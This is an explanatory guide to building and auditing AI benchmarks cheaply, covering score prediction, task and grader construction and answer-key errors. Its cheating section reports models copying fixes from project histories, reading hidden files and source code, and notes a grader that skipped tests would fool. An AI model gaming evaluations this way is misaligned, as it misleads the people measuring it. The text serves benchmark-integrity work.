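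In a 2025 preprint, Zhou and colleagues explain a model's failures by comparing its abilities with the demands of each question. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 should fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low. The same comparison helps explain the scores of DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model with abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in inductive reasoning. It scored 90.5% on the school mathematics test GSM8K, where a typical question demands 2, 1 and 0 on these scales. It scored 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH, an olympiad-level test, where questions demand around 4 and sometimes 5.

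Comparing the two profiles gives a rough prediction. For their main results, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate random forest, which combines many simple decision trees, for each model. Each forest takes a question's 18 ratings and its guessability and returns the probability that the model will answer correctly. They measured the forests' accuracy as the chance that a question the model got right receives a higher probability than one it got wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5, as does predicting the model's average score for every question.

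The random forest predictor scored 0.84 on questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A language model fine-tuned to make the same predictions from the text of each question did about as well on familiar tasks and scored 0.79 on new ones. A predictor that used averaged word representations scored 0.74 on new tasks. Both fell much further than the random forest on new benchmarks. On new tasks, the random forest was only slightly better than the fine-tuned model, but it took about four seconds per model on a laptop chip, while the fine-tuned model took around 300 GPU hours.

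For a group building a benchmark, the relevant figure is 0.75, which means that about one pair in four comes out in the wrong order. Results on an unfiltered benchmark may be worse, because Zhou and colleagues removed over a quarter of their original questions, mostly for apparent flaws or because two AI graders disagreed about an answer. They tested only text questions. Long agent tasks, where many of today's frontier models fail, may need additional scales.

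The scales also have too few difficult questions. The best of the 15 models, OpenAI's o1, answered a sizable share of level-5 questions correctly, so some of the highest ability estimates are extrapolations. A later set of 19,535 questions, in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026), has none at level 5 on any scale. Even a few hundred new difficult questions, written by subject experts, could make the scales more useful for evaluating frontier models.

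### Linking the scales to people

In the original rubrics, about a tenth as many people are supposed to be able to answer correctly at each level as at the level below. Zhou and colleagues used this as a rule of thumb and left proper calibration to later work. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) tried to check it in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, using questions from five sources, including the school tests PISA and TIMSS and the reasoning test ICAR. Nobody has given these questions to a representative sample of humanity, so the researchers gave language models a description of the people who took each test, along with their success rate, and asked the models to estimate the success rate for the whole world.

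In a test of the approach on a smaller problem with a known answer, the models estimated a full group's success rate from that of a subgroup. On ICAR, their average error was 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with about 7 for using the subgroup's rate unchanged. On TIMSS, which covers many countries, the errors were 12 to 16 points, and the models' estimates correlated less well with the true rates (roughly 0.5 to 0.7) than the unadjusted subgroup rates did (about 0.83).

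The estimated increase in difficulty from one level to the next varies widely between scales. Moving up one level cuts the share of people who succeed by a factor of about 32 for volume, 17 for attention, 5 for general knowledge and close to 1 for comprehension. The comprehension figure would mean that higher levels are barely harder for people. If these figures are roughly right, a model with an ability of 4 on two scales may be exceptional by human standards on one and ordinary on the other.

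This is a problem for claims about human-level AI, but it matters much less for predicting a model's answers. A random forest uses only the order of the levels, so stretching or squeezing a scale doesn't change its predictions. A small group interested in prediction can ignore the calibration for now.

### Forecasts by people and by models

Experts can forecast results for which no useful table of scores exists. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions about AI from specialists and experienced forecasters, has a forecast of 14% for 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult competitive programming problems. Models reached 33%. The forecast was less than half the actual score, but it may have been off by only about eight months. That is how long a model would take to cover the gap, 1.1 in log-odds, at the pace in the law faculty's pilot.

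One missed forecast is weak evidence about forecasters in general, but benchmark builders can also underestimate models, as Adamczewski did with MirrorCode. People who write hard tasks may be especially prone to this because they know how much work a task would take a person.

Language models can make forecasts too. Zeng and Papailiopoulos asked GPT-5.5 to predict a model's score on a benchmark from the scores of five similar models. Given the names of the models and benchmarks, it had a median error of 3.5 points, which beat BenchPress. Without the names, its error rose to 4.7 points, slightly worse than BenchPress. Some of its accuracy may therefore come from remembering published leaderboards, which won't help with a benchmark that nobody has run.

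A forecast needs to specify the benchmark version, the harness, the number of attempts, any spending limit and the date, so that someone else can check whether it was right. Suppose a forecaster in March 2026 had predicted a best score of 60% on ARC-AGI-3 by September, without specifying the harness. The prediction would have been nearly right for the standard harness but 40 points too low for the one adapted to OpenAI's system.

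A forecast should give a range or a probability so that others can score the forecaster over time. For yes-or-no questions, the Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower is better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. It takes dozens of forecasts to distinguish skill from luck.

### What makes predictions fail

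New training methods can make all these approaches less reliable, because each one learns from existing models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos split their models into thirds by release date and found that data from the oldest third predicted the newest third's performance significantly worse than data from the middle third did. Zhou and colleagues point out that their reasoning scales may have provided little information about the models that were common until 2024, but became informative when reasoning models spread in 2025. A method that keeps only what distinguished past models could have dropped those scales just before they became useful.

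Better elicitation can make a prediction wrong even when the model stays the same. Earlier scores could not have shown how much GPT-5.6 Sol could gain from new settings on ARC-AGI-3. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that even a change of harness can move a score by more than five points, which is larger than BenchPress's median error. BenchPress predicts the score a developer or leaderboard would probably report, and a careful rerun could give a different result.

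Predictions are also less accurate for frontier models because there are few of them. BenchPress predicts better when its table contains another model with a very similar pattern of scores, and a model that scores well above the rest may have no such match. Item response theory can't assign a definite difficulty to a question that no model has answered correctly, since any sufficiently high value fits the data, yet these are the questions benchmark builders want to know about.

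Correlated errors make a prediction look more certain than it is. Basic item response theory treats a model's answers as independent once its ability is known, but a model that misses one question tends to miss others that share its source or trick. In their supplement, Zhou and colleagues cite a study which found that accounting for these correlations can change model rankings on major benchmarks. If every pair of 20 questions has a correlation of 0.2, the set gives about as much information on the average score as four independent questions (20 / (1 + 19 × 0.2) ≈ 4.2). Models trained in similar ways and forecasters who read the same news also tend to make correlated errors, and averaging their predictions doesn't remove an error they all share.

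A group can partly test its prediction method before publishing a prediction by setting aside the newest models' scores, fitting the method to the older models and comparing its predictions with the scores it set aside. It should also try a simple rule, such as giving each new model the score of the same developer's previous one. If the simple rule predicts as well, the more complex method isn't worth using for that benchmark.

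## Building tasks and graders on a small budget

Writing a hard question takes much less work than determining whether an answer is right. In an afternoon, a doctoral student could list a hundred things that no model can do. But someone then has to work out the correct answers, or build a grader that accepts good answers and rejects bad ones, and check that it does.

Small groups can cut costs by using work others have already done. For example, a programmer may have fixed a bug and written a test for the fix, or a working program may already show the correct output. Specialists can answer questions in their own field faster than anyone else, and some will do it for a prize or co-authorship.

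### Existing records: SWE-bench

People wrote the tests for HumanEval, an earlier set of short coding problems. John Yang told Snorkel AI that he and Carlos Jimenez could not afford that, so they looked for existing tests and found them on GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. Users report bugs or request features there in posts called issues. To address an issue, a programmer submits a proposed change to the code, called a pull request, and the project's maintainers merge it if they approve.

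*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept 2,294, or about one in 39. In an invented example of how an issue becomes a task, a user reports that a calendar program crashes on 29 February. A programmer submits a fix and a new test that enters this date, and the maintainers merge both.

1. The collection software selects the pull request because the maintainers merged it, its text mentions the issue, and it changes a test file.
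2. The software splits the change in two. Edits to test files become the hidden tests, and the remaining edits become the reference solution.
3. The issue becomes the task description. The software includes comments on the issue only if people wrote them before work on the fix began, because later ones might give the solution away.
4. The software restores the old version of the program, adds the new tests and runs them. The 29 February test fails. It then applies the reference solution and runs the tests again, and this time the test passes.
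5. The software discards the task if no test changes from fail to pass, or if the program won't install. It also discards tasks whose tests call a function that the fix introduced, since nobody could guess the function's name from the issue.

A model receives the issue and the old code, and its solution counts only if every test passes. The fail-to-pass tests, which fail before the reference fix and pass after it, check whether the model fixed the reported problem. The other tests pass both before and after the reference fix, and they check whether the model broke something that used to work. A typical task has 51 of these other tests, but in 60% of tasks, whether the model is judged to have fixed the problem depends on a single fail-to-pass test, written to check one particular fix. Some of the faults that OpenAI later found come from using tests for a purpose their writers didn't intend.

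Yang says he and Jimenez sketched the idea on a whiteboard in one day in June 2023. Finding the tasks was not hard either, but they spent the next three or four months on reproducibility, which means getting the same result when someone else runs the same task on another computer. Old versions of a program often need old versions of other software, and a test may fail because one of these is missing. Jimenez and colleagues set up an environment by hand for each release, because one per task would have taken too much manual work and one per project would not have suited the older versions. They also copied every project so that later changes by its owners could not break the tasks.

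Yang regrets that the first version used conda, which keeps a project's packages separate but relies on the rest of the computer. Jimenez had suggested Docker, which packs a program and nearly everything it needs into a container that behaves almost the same on any machine. Yang thought Docker was too heavy, but now says Jimenez was completely right. A group starting today should use containers from the first task.

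Other fields have records that could work similarly. The law faculty from the earlier example could use judgments in which a court states that it is overruling a precedent. GitHub was so useful because each record contained a problem, an accepted solution and an automatic check, and few fields record all three. Public records may also be in a model's training data. Most of the models that Jimenez and colleagues tested did about as well on pull requests from before 2023 as on later ones, but those were 2023 models. Builders can reduce the risk by collecting new records after a model's training ends.

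### Experts who check each other: GPQA

Many subjects have no ready-made answers, so experts have to write both the questions and the answers. But few other people can tell whether an expert has made a mistake. The GPQA benchmark dealt with this by giving each question to people with and without the relevant training. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, a 2026 paper that uses GPQA, describes it as 448 multiple-choice questions with four options each.

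A specialist in biology, physics or chemistry writes each question. Other experts in the same field, who have or are pursuing a PhD, then try to answer it. Finally, highly skilled people from outside the field try it with unrestricted web access, spending over 30 minutes on average.

The experts got 65% right, or 74% after discounting mistakes they identified in hindsight. The non-experts got 34%, compared with 25% for guessing. Half an hour of searching therefore didn't help intelligent non-experts much, and the large gap between the groups suggests that the questions require specialist knowledge.

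The pattern of answers also helps sort the questions. If the experts agree with the answer key and the non-experts don't, the question is probably sound and hard. If the experts disagree with the key, the key may be wrong or the wording unclear. If everyone answers correctly, the question is too easy. GPQA Diamond, the subset that developers usually report, contains the 198 questions that both experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

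Requiring two experts to agree with the key is a strong check. If the key is wrong and both experts guess at random among the four options, they will both choose the keyed answer only one time in 16. The check is weaker if the writer and the experts learned the same mistake from the same textbook, so it helps to choose experts from different departments.

Checking questions can cost more than writing them. In an example with invented times and pay, a group commissions 100 questions. Each takes two hours to write, and two experts and three non-experts then spend half an hour each checking it, for a total of 4.5 hours per question. At $50 an hour, the 100 questions cost $22,500. If 44% pass, as in the Diamond subset, each usable question costs about $510. A university group may be able to swap checking hours with another department, since each can provide non-experts for the other's questions.

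Paying writers a flat fee per question rewards speed, so a group can encourage quality by adding a bonus for each question that the experts answer correctly and the outsiders get wrong. The group can calculate the bonus from the results of the checks it already runs.

### Machine-made tests: ProgramBench

SWE-bench's method needs projects with suitable tests, and many have none. Of the 200 programs in *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), 59 came without any tests. Most of the existing tests check individual functions, so a correct program organised differently would fail them. *ProgramBench* avoids this problem by using the original program as the answer key. As in MirrorCode, the model gets the documentation and a copy of the program that it can run but not read.

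ProgramBench is mostly Meta's work. Eleven of its 12 authors list Meta as an affiliation, one jointly with Stanford and another with Harvard, and the twelfth is at Stanford. The code is in Meta's public collection, and Meta presumably paid for most of the work. But the method is cheap enough for a university group to copy.

The compression program zstd shows how it works.

1. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 turns zstd's source code into a working program and records the commands it used.
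2. The agent reads the source code, the documentation and any existing tests, then writes new tests that run the program and check what it does. One test compresses some random data and asks zstd to verify the file, which should succeed. It then overwrites one byte in the middle and asks again, and this time zstd should report an error.
3. The agent measures which lines of zstd's code the tests have run, and writes more tests to reach the lines they missed.
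4. A checking program flags weak tests for the agent to rewrite. The builders then throw out any test that the original zstd doesn't pass every time, and any that a dummy program passes.
5. The agent removes the source code and every description of how zstd works inside. The builders copy the finished program into a fresh container, where a model can run it but not read it.

The last step replaced a simpler one, in which the agent deleted the source code from the container where it had built the program. The agent often missed hidden files and caches, which models then found during the test.

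Yang and colleagues call their method agent-driven fuzzing. Ordinary fuzzing feeds a program many random or slightly altered inputs, whereas here the agent chooses inputs for a reason. Measuring the lines in step 3 greatly increased the number of tests. The agent wrote about 28 tests per program when given one request for a thorough set, and about 52 when given six narrower requests. With step 3, the median was 750.

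In a comparison on 100 programs, the generated tests ran 79.7% of the lines of code on average, and the projects' own tests ran 56.8%. This comparison favours the generated tests, because many projects never tried to test the whole program. Yang and colleagues also picked 12 projects with serious tests of the program's behaviour. On these, the projects' own tests ran 66.1% of the lines and the generated ones 62.2%. For FFmpeg the figures were 59% and 47%. The generated tests are therefore roughly as thorough as good human ones on average, but noticeably less thorough for some of the largest programs.

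A test can also run a line of code without checking its result. For example, a program that does nothing would pass a test that asks for the help page and checks only that the program didn't crash. Without the checks for weak tests, a dummy program passed 18.5% of a typical task's tests. With them it passed 3.7%, and the builders then removed those tests as well. Four frontier models scored 20 to 30 percentage points lower on the stricter tests, but their ranking stayed the same. The weak tests might have been enough for a group that cared only about the ranking, but their scores would have greatly overstated what the models could do.

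The agent could spend at most $3 on each of its three jobs, which limited spending to $9 per program and $1,800 for all 200, excluding staff, trial runs and programs that didn't work out. Testing nine models on the finished benchmark cost about $9,000 in fees, based on the paper's average costs. A group that can afford to build 200 tasks may therefore be unable to afford to test models on them.

Every model scored zero at launch, partly because a model has to pass every test and a typical program has 770. A program with a 99% chance of passing each test, independently of the others, would pass all 770 about once in 2,000 attempts. The best of the models, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs.

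The same rule means that a single faulty test can make a program impossible to solve. If one test in 1,000 required something that no model could discover, about 54% of programs with 770 tests would contain at least one such test. Yang and colleagues checked for this problem and found no test that used an undocumented command. They also identified five programs whose output might depend on details such as rounding, and found no tests of those details. These results are reassuring, but they come from the builders' own audit of nearly 250,000 tests.

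### Open calls: Humanity's Last Exam and Terminal-Bench

A group can also ask strangers to submit tasks. This brings in a wider range of knowledge than any one department has, but the group then has to work out which submissions are good.

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI ran the largest such call. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes 2,500 public questions from nearly 1,000 contributors in 50 countries. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. At least 1,950 of the public questions won no money, so co-authorship may have mattered as much as the prizes.

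One published question is how many pairs of tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Questions like this had to pass several checks.

1. The contributor entered the question, the answer and a full explanation on the organisers' website.
2. Several frontier models tried to answer it. A question with a short written answer went forward only if every model failed. For multiple choice, one model could succeed, since it might have guessed.
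3. Between one and three reviewers with a graduate degree in the field commented on the question, and the contributor could improve it.
4. The organisers and reviewers they had trained chose the final questions from those that had done well in the first round.

Contributors made over 70,000 attempts to write questions the models would get wrong, and about 13,000 questions went on to reviewers. At two ten-minute reviews per question, the first round alone would have taken about 4,300 hours. With the same success rate, a department that wanted 50 questions would need about 1,400 attempts, 260 questions for review and 87 hours of reviewers' time. A department could manage this, and it could offer much smaller prizes.

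The second step is adversarial filtering, which means keeping only the tasks that a chosen model got wrong. It removes easy questions and takes almost no staff time, but it also favours questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers one of these correctly is marked wrong. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with a wrong answer key, and the models can solve 80% of the other 950. The filter keeps 190 sound questions and probably all 50 faulty ones, which raises the share of faulty questions from 5% to 21%.

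Reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam needed to be good at catching wrong answers, but the organisers did not expect them to verify a solution in full if it would take more than five minutes. Few people could check the answer to its question about hummingbird tendons in that time, for example. After an audit by outside experts, Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers. Small groups should probably collect fewer questions and have someone solve each one from scratch.

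Contributors to Terminal-Bench do more work per task. Version 2.0 has only 89 tasks, which people wrote and verified by hand. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists the four parts of each task: instructions in plain English, a container with the necessary files, a set of tests, and a reference solution.

For example, a contributor might put a damaged customer database in a container and ask the agent to recover the records. The tests would compare the recovered records with the originals. The reference solution would show one way to recover them, so the organisers could check that the task is possible, which is hard to do for a question that comes with only an answer. The contributor should also run the tests on the damaged database before any repair, to make sure that an agent can't pass by doing nothing.

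Bercovich advises contributors to explore the container themselves and to watch real agents attempt the task. He also wants tests to accept any correct result, so the database tests should not require a particular recovery tool.

Yang thinks Terminal-Bench attracted contributors because they could add their own task and see frontier models tested on it. This incentive costs the organisers nothing, but it works only if people expect developers to use the benchmark. An unknown group with a new benchmark may have to offer contributors co-authorship or money at first.

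Open calls also collect the tasks people choose to submit, which may differ from their everyday work. *TerminalWorld* (2026) argues that the tasks in existing terminal benchmarks often differ from programmers' real work, so a high score may not mean that an agent is good at routine jobs. Scores based on 89 tasks are also imprecise. If an agent solves 58% of them, the 95% confidence interval extends about ten percentage points in either direction.

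### Comparing the costs

The four sources suit different groups. A group with programmers but little money would probably do best with existing records or machine-made tests, while one with many specialist colleagues could follow GPQA's approach. The GPQA amounts come from the invented example above.

| Source | Staff time | Money | Main risk of error | What it can't cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
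| Existing records (SWE-bench) | Three or four months, mostly on reproducibility | Little, because the answers and tests already exist | Tests that reject a correct solution or accept an incomplete one | Work that leaves no public record of a problem and its solution |
| Experts who check each other (GPQA) | About 4.5 hours per question | About $510 per usable question at $50 an hour | Mistakes that the writer and the checkers share | Long tasks, and questions without one definite answer |
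| Machine-made tests (ProgramBench) | Mostly designing the process and auditing the results | Up to $9 per task in model fees | Weak tests, and tests of behaviour that nobody could discover | Tasks with no working original; the speed and readability of the code |
| Open calls (Humanity's Last Exam, Terminal-Bench) | Possibly thousands of hours of review for a large call | From nothing to $500,000 in prizes | Wrong answers that get past short reviews | Whatever contributors find too dull to submit |

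A group can combine them. ProgramBench did so on a small scale, as about a fifth of its tests came from the projects themselves.

### Where models can help, and where a person has to check

Yang thinks models can do three jobs in building a benchmark: setting up the software environment, writing the tests and inventing the tasks. Setting up the environment is the safest job to give them, because it is obvious whether a program runs. It was also usually the most expensive of the agent's three jobs in ProgramBench, and the same kind of work took a long time on SWE-bench. To invent tasks, Yang's SWE-smith project has a model break working code until some tests fail, and the original code serves as the solution.

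Tests need more supervision, because a bad test can look fine. *BenchMeUp* (2026) goes further than ProgramBench and builds whole software benchmarks from a written description. One of its automatic checks accepts a solution if no test fails. A model could pass this check by marking the test to be skipped, since a skipped test can't fail. Before any model is run against the grader, a person should spend an hour trying to cheat it, and may well notice a gap like this.

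A person also has to decide what counts as cheating. Yang and colleagues first allowed models to use the internet but told them not to look up the source code. They then had nine language-model judges read the trajectories. For three of the four models tested, a majority of the judges found cheating on 20% to 36% of tasks, but on 40% to 57% of tasks the judges did not all agree. In one case, a model had read the code of third-party software that the original program relied on, which five judges called cheating and four did not. More judges would not have helped, because the rule was unclear. Yang and colleagues solved the problem by cutting off internet access.

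Using a single model to write the tests might also favour other models from the same developer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote ProgramBench's tests, and the three models that came closest to solving any tasks were all Claude models. They may have been the best of the nine at programming, but code and tests written by one developer's models might also cover the same unusual inputs, which would raise those models' scores. A group could check this cheaply by having another developer's model write tests for 20 of the programs and comparing the scores.

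For the law faculty, a model could search the court files and suggest rulings that weaken each precedent, and two lawyers could independently decide whether each suggestion was right. With 300 precedents, five suggestions for each and five minutes per decision, this would take the lawyers 250 hours in total. But the answer key would contain only rulings that a model can find. An agent that found a ruling the first model had missed would lose marks for it, even though the benchmark is supposed to measure the ability to find such rulings. The lawyers should therefore add rulings from textbooks and commentaries, and look up any unexpected ruling an agent reports before marking it wrong.

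## Checking that a low score is the model's failure

A very low score on a new benchmark may mean that the tasks are too hard for current models, that the answer key is wrong, or that the tests reject good work. Even well-funded benchmarks with expert reviewers have had faults in 16% to 42% of their tasks, so a small group should expect faults in its own benchmark and look for them before release.

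A research group can sensibly start with the checks that need no frontier model, by reading the tasks and answers and then trying to fool the grader. It can then check what real agents did and what shortcuts they could take. After that, it can choose which tasks to keep and decide what it can claim from the score.

### Wrong answers and unfair tests

The review that produced SWE-bench Verified is a useful example to follow because OpenAI published its method. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers checked 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks, with three people on each. The developers first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks labelled by OpenAI's engineers. They rated each task from 0 to 3 on how unclear its description was and how likely its tests were to reject a valid solution. OpenAI discarded any task that got a 2 or 3 from even one person.

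In one faulty task, a user of the scikit-learn library notices that a function ignores a setting called "copy" and asks whether they have missed something. To pass the hidden test, the program must warn that the setting is deprecated, using the exact wording that the maintainers agreed on in a discussion the model can't see.

Reviewers of SWE-bench objected to 38.3% of the task descriptions and 61.1% of the tests, and OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks overall to create SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score was 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the Verified version. Some of the increase may come from an easier mix of tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, so flaws in the benchmark caused a good part of the original low score.

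Discarding a task after a single objection removes some sound tasks along with the faulty ones. Suppose each reviewer independently notices 70% of faulty tasks and wrongly objects to 10% of sound ones. Three reviewers would then remove 97% of the faulty tasks (1 − 0.3³) but also 27% of the sound ones (1 − 0.9³). Requiring two objections lowers these figures to 78% and 3%. A group with thousands of tasks can accept losing more sound tasks, but one with only 100 should repair tasks that draw an objection instead of discarding them.

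Even the strict rule let many faulty tasks through. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked their objections. They found serious faults in at least 59.4%:

- In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests demanded a particular implementation. For example, the tests for a task from pylint, a code-checking tool, import a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentions.
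- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things outside the description. One description covers a single bug in the mathematics library SymPy, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

OpenAI audited 138 tasks that o3 struggled with and found errors in 82 of them (59.4%), so that rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. Those 82 tasks are 16% of the full 500, and the true share could be higher because the audit left out the other 362.

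An earlier audit gave a lower figure. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) read 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the top five leaderboard entries had solved, and judged 14 invalid. From this they estimated that 5% to 10% of the whole benchmark was faulty. OpenAI had more reviewers and looked at more tasks, which may explain much of the difference. But auditors also have to decide what a good programmer could reasonably guess from a vague description, so a group should publish its criteria along with its error rate.

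Faulty tasks make up a larger share of failures as models improve. If 16% of the tasks are impossible, they account for about 18% of the failures of a model that scores 10%, but 80% of the failures of a model that scores 80%. In practice, models sometimes pass tasks that look impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which OpenAI treated as a sign of contamination. A builder should look closely at any such success, since the answer may have been in the model's training data.

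SWE-bench Pro, a later benchmark with longer tasks, has similar faults. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. Coding agents that could run the tests and inspect the code then examined the flagged tasks several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks (27.4%). Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%).

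OpenAI's models are scored on these benchmarks, so the company has an interest in blaming the benchmarks for failures. However, a critic who audited the whole set alone reached a similar result. That audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. OpenAI's total also includes tasks whose main fault is weak tests that let incomplete fixes pass. Without those tasks, its two figures fall to about 23% and 25%, near the top of the critic's range.

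The SWE-bench Pro audit also suggests that small groups could save reviewers' time by having an agent pick out suspicious tasks and having people review only those. Agents and engineers disagreed about some types of fault, but "not broken" was never the engineers' most common verdict on a flagged task. The engineers noticed weak tests more than twice as often as the agents did, so human reviewers should pay special attention to what the tests fail to check.

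### Errors in expert answer keys

Questions with written answers have similar flaws. Expert mathematicians reviewed every FrontierMath problem, but when Epoch AI had a random sample reviewed again, the reviewers found errors in about one problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Together these make up 42% of the original 350.

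The early second reviews therefore missed most of the errors. One plausible reason is that a reviewer who reads a convincing solution tends to follow its reasoning, including its mistakes, while someone who solves the problem alone may reach a different answer. Researchers can now run an inexpensive version of this check by having strong models solve the problems independently. If several models agree on an answer that differs from the key, an expert should recheck the key, though the models may all be making the same mistake.

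FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for reading scientific literature, audited 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions from Humanity's Last Exam. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. The exam's builders estimated expert disagreement across all subjects at 15.4%. The gap between 30% and 15.4% is hard to interpret because FutureHouse covered only two subjects and relied partly on an AI agent. Papers also contain errors, so a contradicting paper doesn't prove an official answer wrong.

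FutureHouse then released a smaller set of checked questions, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. A university department could do the same for its own subject.

Having outside experts attempt the tasks, as GPQA's builders did, also shows whether the tasks are solvable. In *The Ideal Benchmark*, Hoehing recommends using trusted people rather than paid crowd workers, who are often inattentive and may now use AI. This check doesn't work for tasks that humans can't do, such as rebuilding FFmpeg in a month, so those need a reference solution.

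A group that can't recheck every task should recheck the ones that every model failed, which will yield the most faults per hour, and a random sample, which is necessary to estimate the error rate for the whole benchmark. Finding five faulty tasks in a random sample of 50 would suggest a rate of 10%, with a 95% range from about 4% to 21%. Finding none would still be compatible with a rate of up to about 6%.

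### Graders that reward the wrong thing

The agent that did nothing passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks because of a different kind of fault. A customer service grader may compare the airline's database after the conversation with the correct final state. When the agent should refuse a request, the correct state is an unchanged database, so an agent that never replies passes. The grader could avoid this by also checking that the agent told the customer why it refused.

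Fake agents are quick to write and cost almost nothing to run. One should do nothing, and another should give the same answer every time. For the law faculty's benchmark, a third could return every ruling in the collection. It would score 100% if the grader only counted how many of the correct rulings the agent returned.

Tests can also be too strict. The reference solution has to pass them, but this is a weak check because the same person often writes both. A better check is to have a second programmer solve a few tasks from the description alone. A programmer who chose a different name for pylint's function would have exposed the faulty test.

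Language models used as graders can also be inconsistent. Senior SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark, uses one to help decide whether a solution is "tasteful". In *Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7*, Luu had a coding agent repeat the grading ten times on stored solutions from GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. With the original grading model, the new verdict differed from the official one 23% of the time. When GPT-5.6 Sol was the grader, the number of solutions judged tasteful fell by more than half for both models.

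Most of the verdict's instability came from judgments of relative taste, which flipped in 32% of cases. Judgments against task-specific criteria flipped in only 3%. This is one person's test on two models' solutions, but it suggests that builders should replace general impressions with specific criteria. Repeating the grading and taking the majority verdict would reduce the noise but wouldn't show whether that verdict is right, so a person still has to grade a sample by hand and compare.

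Luu also objects to sharp cut-offs. On Senior SWE-Bench, a solution can't count as tasteful if it is at least twice as long as the reference. One model's 121-line solution passed against a 61-line reference, but one more line would have made it fail. On another task, Claude Opus 4.7 failed with code that looked equivalent to the reference but used more lines. Any length formula is somewhat arbitrary, but a gradual penalty would at least keep one line from deciding the result.

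### Cheating

Cheating can raise a score that would otherwise be low, so benchmark builders have to check for it even when models seem to be doing well. ProgramBench cut off internet access after its judging models flagged up to 36% of strong models' runs for cheating, though the judges often disagreed.

Cutting off the internet doesn't stop a model from finding the answer if it is already in the container. In SWE-bench, some models looked through the project's stored history and copied a fix from a later version. The coding team at FAIR, Meta's research laboratory, noticed this, and Yang told Snorkel AI that others had missed it rather than concealed it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from project histories.

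Benchmark builders can keep the reference solution out of the container by deleting every later version of the code. They can then search the remaining files for distinctive lines from the solution. The search takes a short program and no model calls.

Someone also has to read trajectories, because nobody can write rules against tricks they haven't thought of. Yang advises scrolling through one or two by hand before using software that searches many at once. If 5% of runs involve cheating, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. A reader may still fail to recognise the cheating, so it helps to have already tried to cheat on the same task.

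### Shortcuts

A model can take a shortcut without breaking any rules, and multiple-choice questions are especially vulnerable to this because the writer starts with one true answer and has to invent the others. The true answer may be longer, more cautious or the odd one out, so a model can pick it without understanding the question.

shash42 describes a test for this that needs very little computing:

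1. Hide the questions and keep only the answer options.
2. Use a language model to turn each option into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. Train a simple classifier to pick out the correct options, using most of the questions.
4. Try the classifier on the questions left out of training.

With 1,000 four-option questions, a group could train a classifier on the options alone from 800 questions and test it on the other 200. Guessing would score 25%, give or take about six percentage points, so a score above 31% suggests that the options contain clues to the answer. The result is a minimum, since a better classifier might find more clues. Images can be unnecessary too. A model can answer at least half of the questions in MMMU Pro, a benchmark that tests understanding of images and text together, without seeing the image.

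Agent tasks have no answer options to study, so builders need other ways to find shortcuts. shash42 trains small models on a dataset and reads their outputs, which often reveal tricks he hadn't expected. He has also asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to look for shortcuts in data for a new project, and its findings led his team to rethink the whole evaluation. That is only one success, but trying it costs just a few dollars. He also suggests asking people who improve models for similar tasks how they would raise the score with the least effort.

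If a benchmark is meant to track progress over several years, a shortcut matters even if current models don't use it, because developers will train later models on similar tasks. Some builders object that an unused shortcut doesn't matter, which is reasonable for a test that someone will run once.

Hoehing recommends pairs of questions that differ only in the detail being tested. If a model says that a lamp in a picture is on the table, it may just know that lamps usually are. A second picture, identical except that the lamp is under the table, would show whether the model can tell the difference. Other differences between the pictures can give away the answer. For example, if a question asks which picture shows a red ball in a black bin, and one picture has no red ball, a model can answer without understanding "in".

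The law faculty could do this with pairs of court rulings. The rulings in each pair would discuss the same precedent in similar language, but one would overrule it and the other would find that it didn't apply to the facts. A model that searches for critical phrases would treat them alike.

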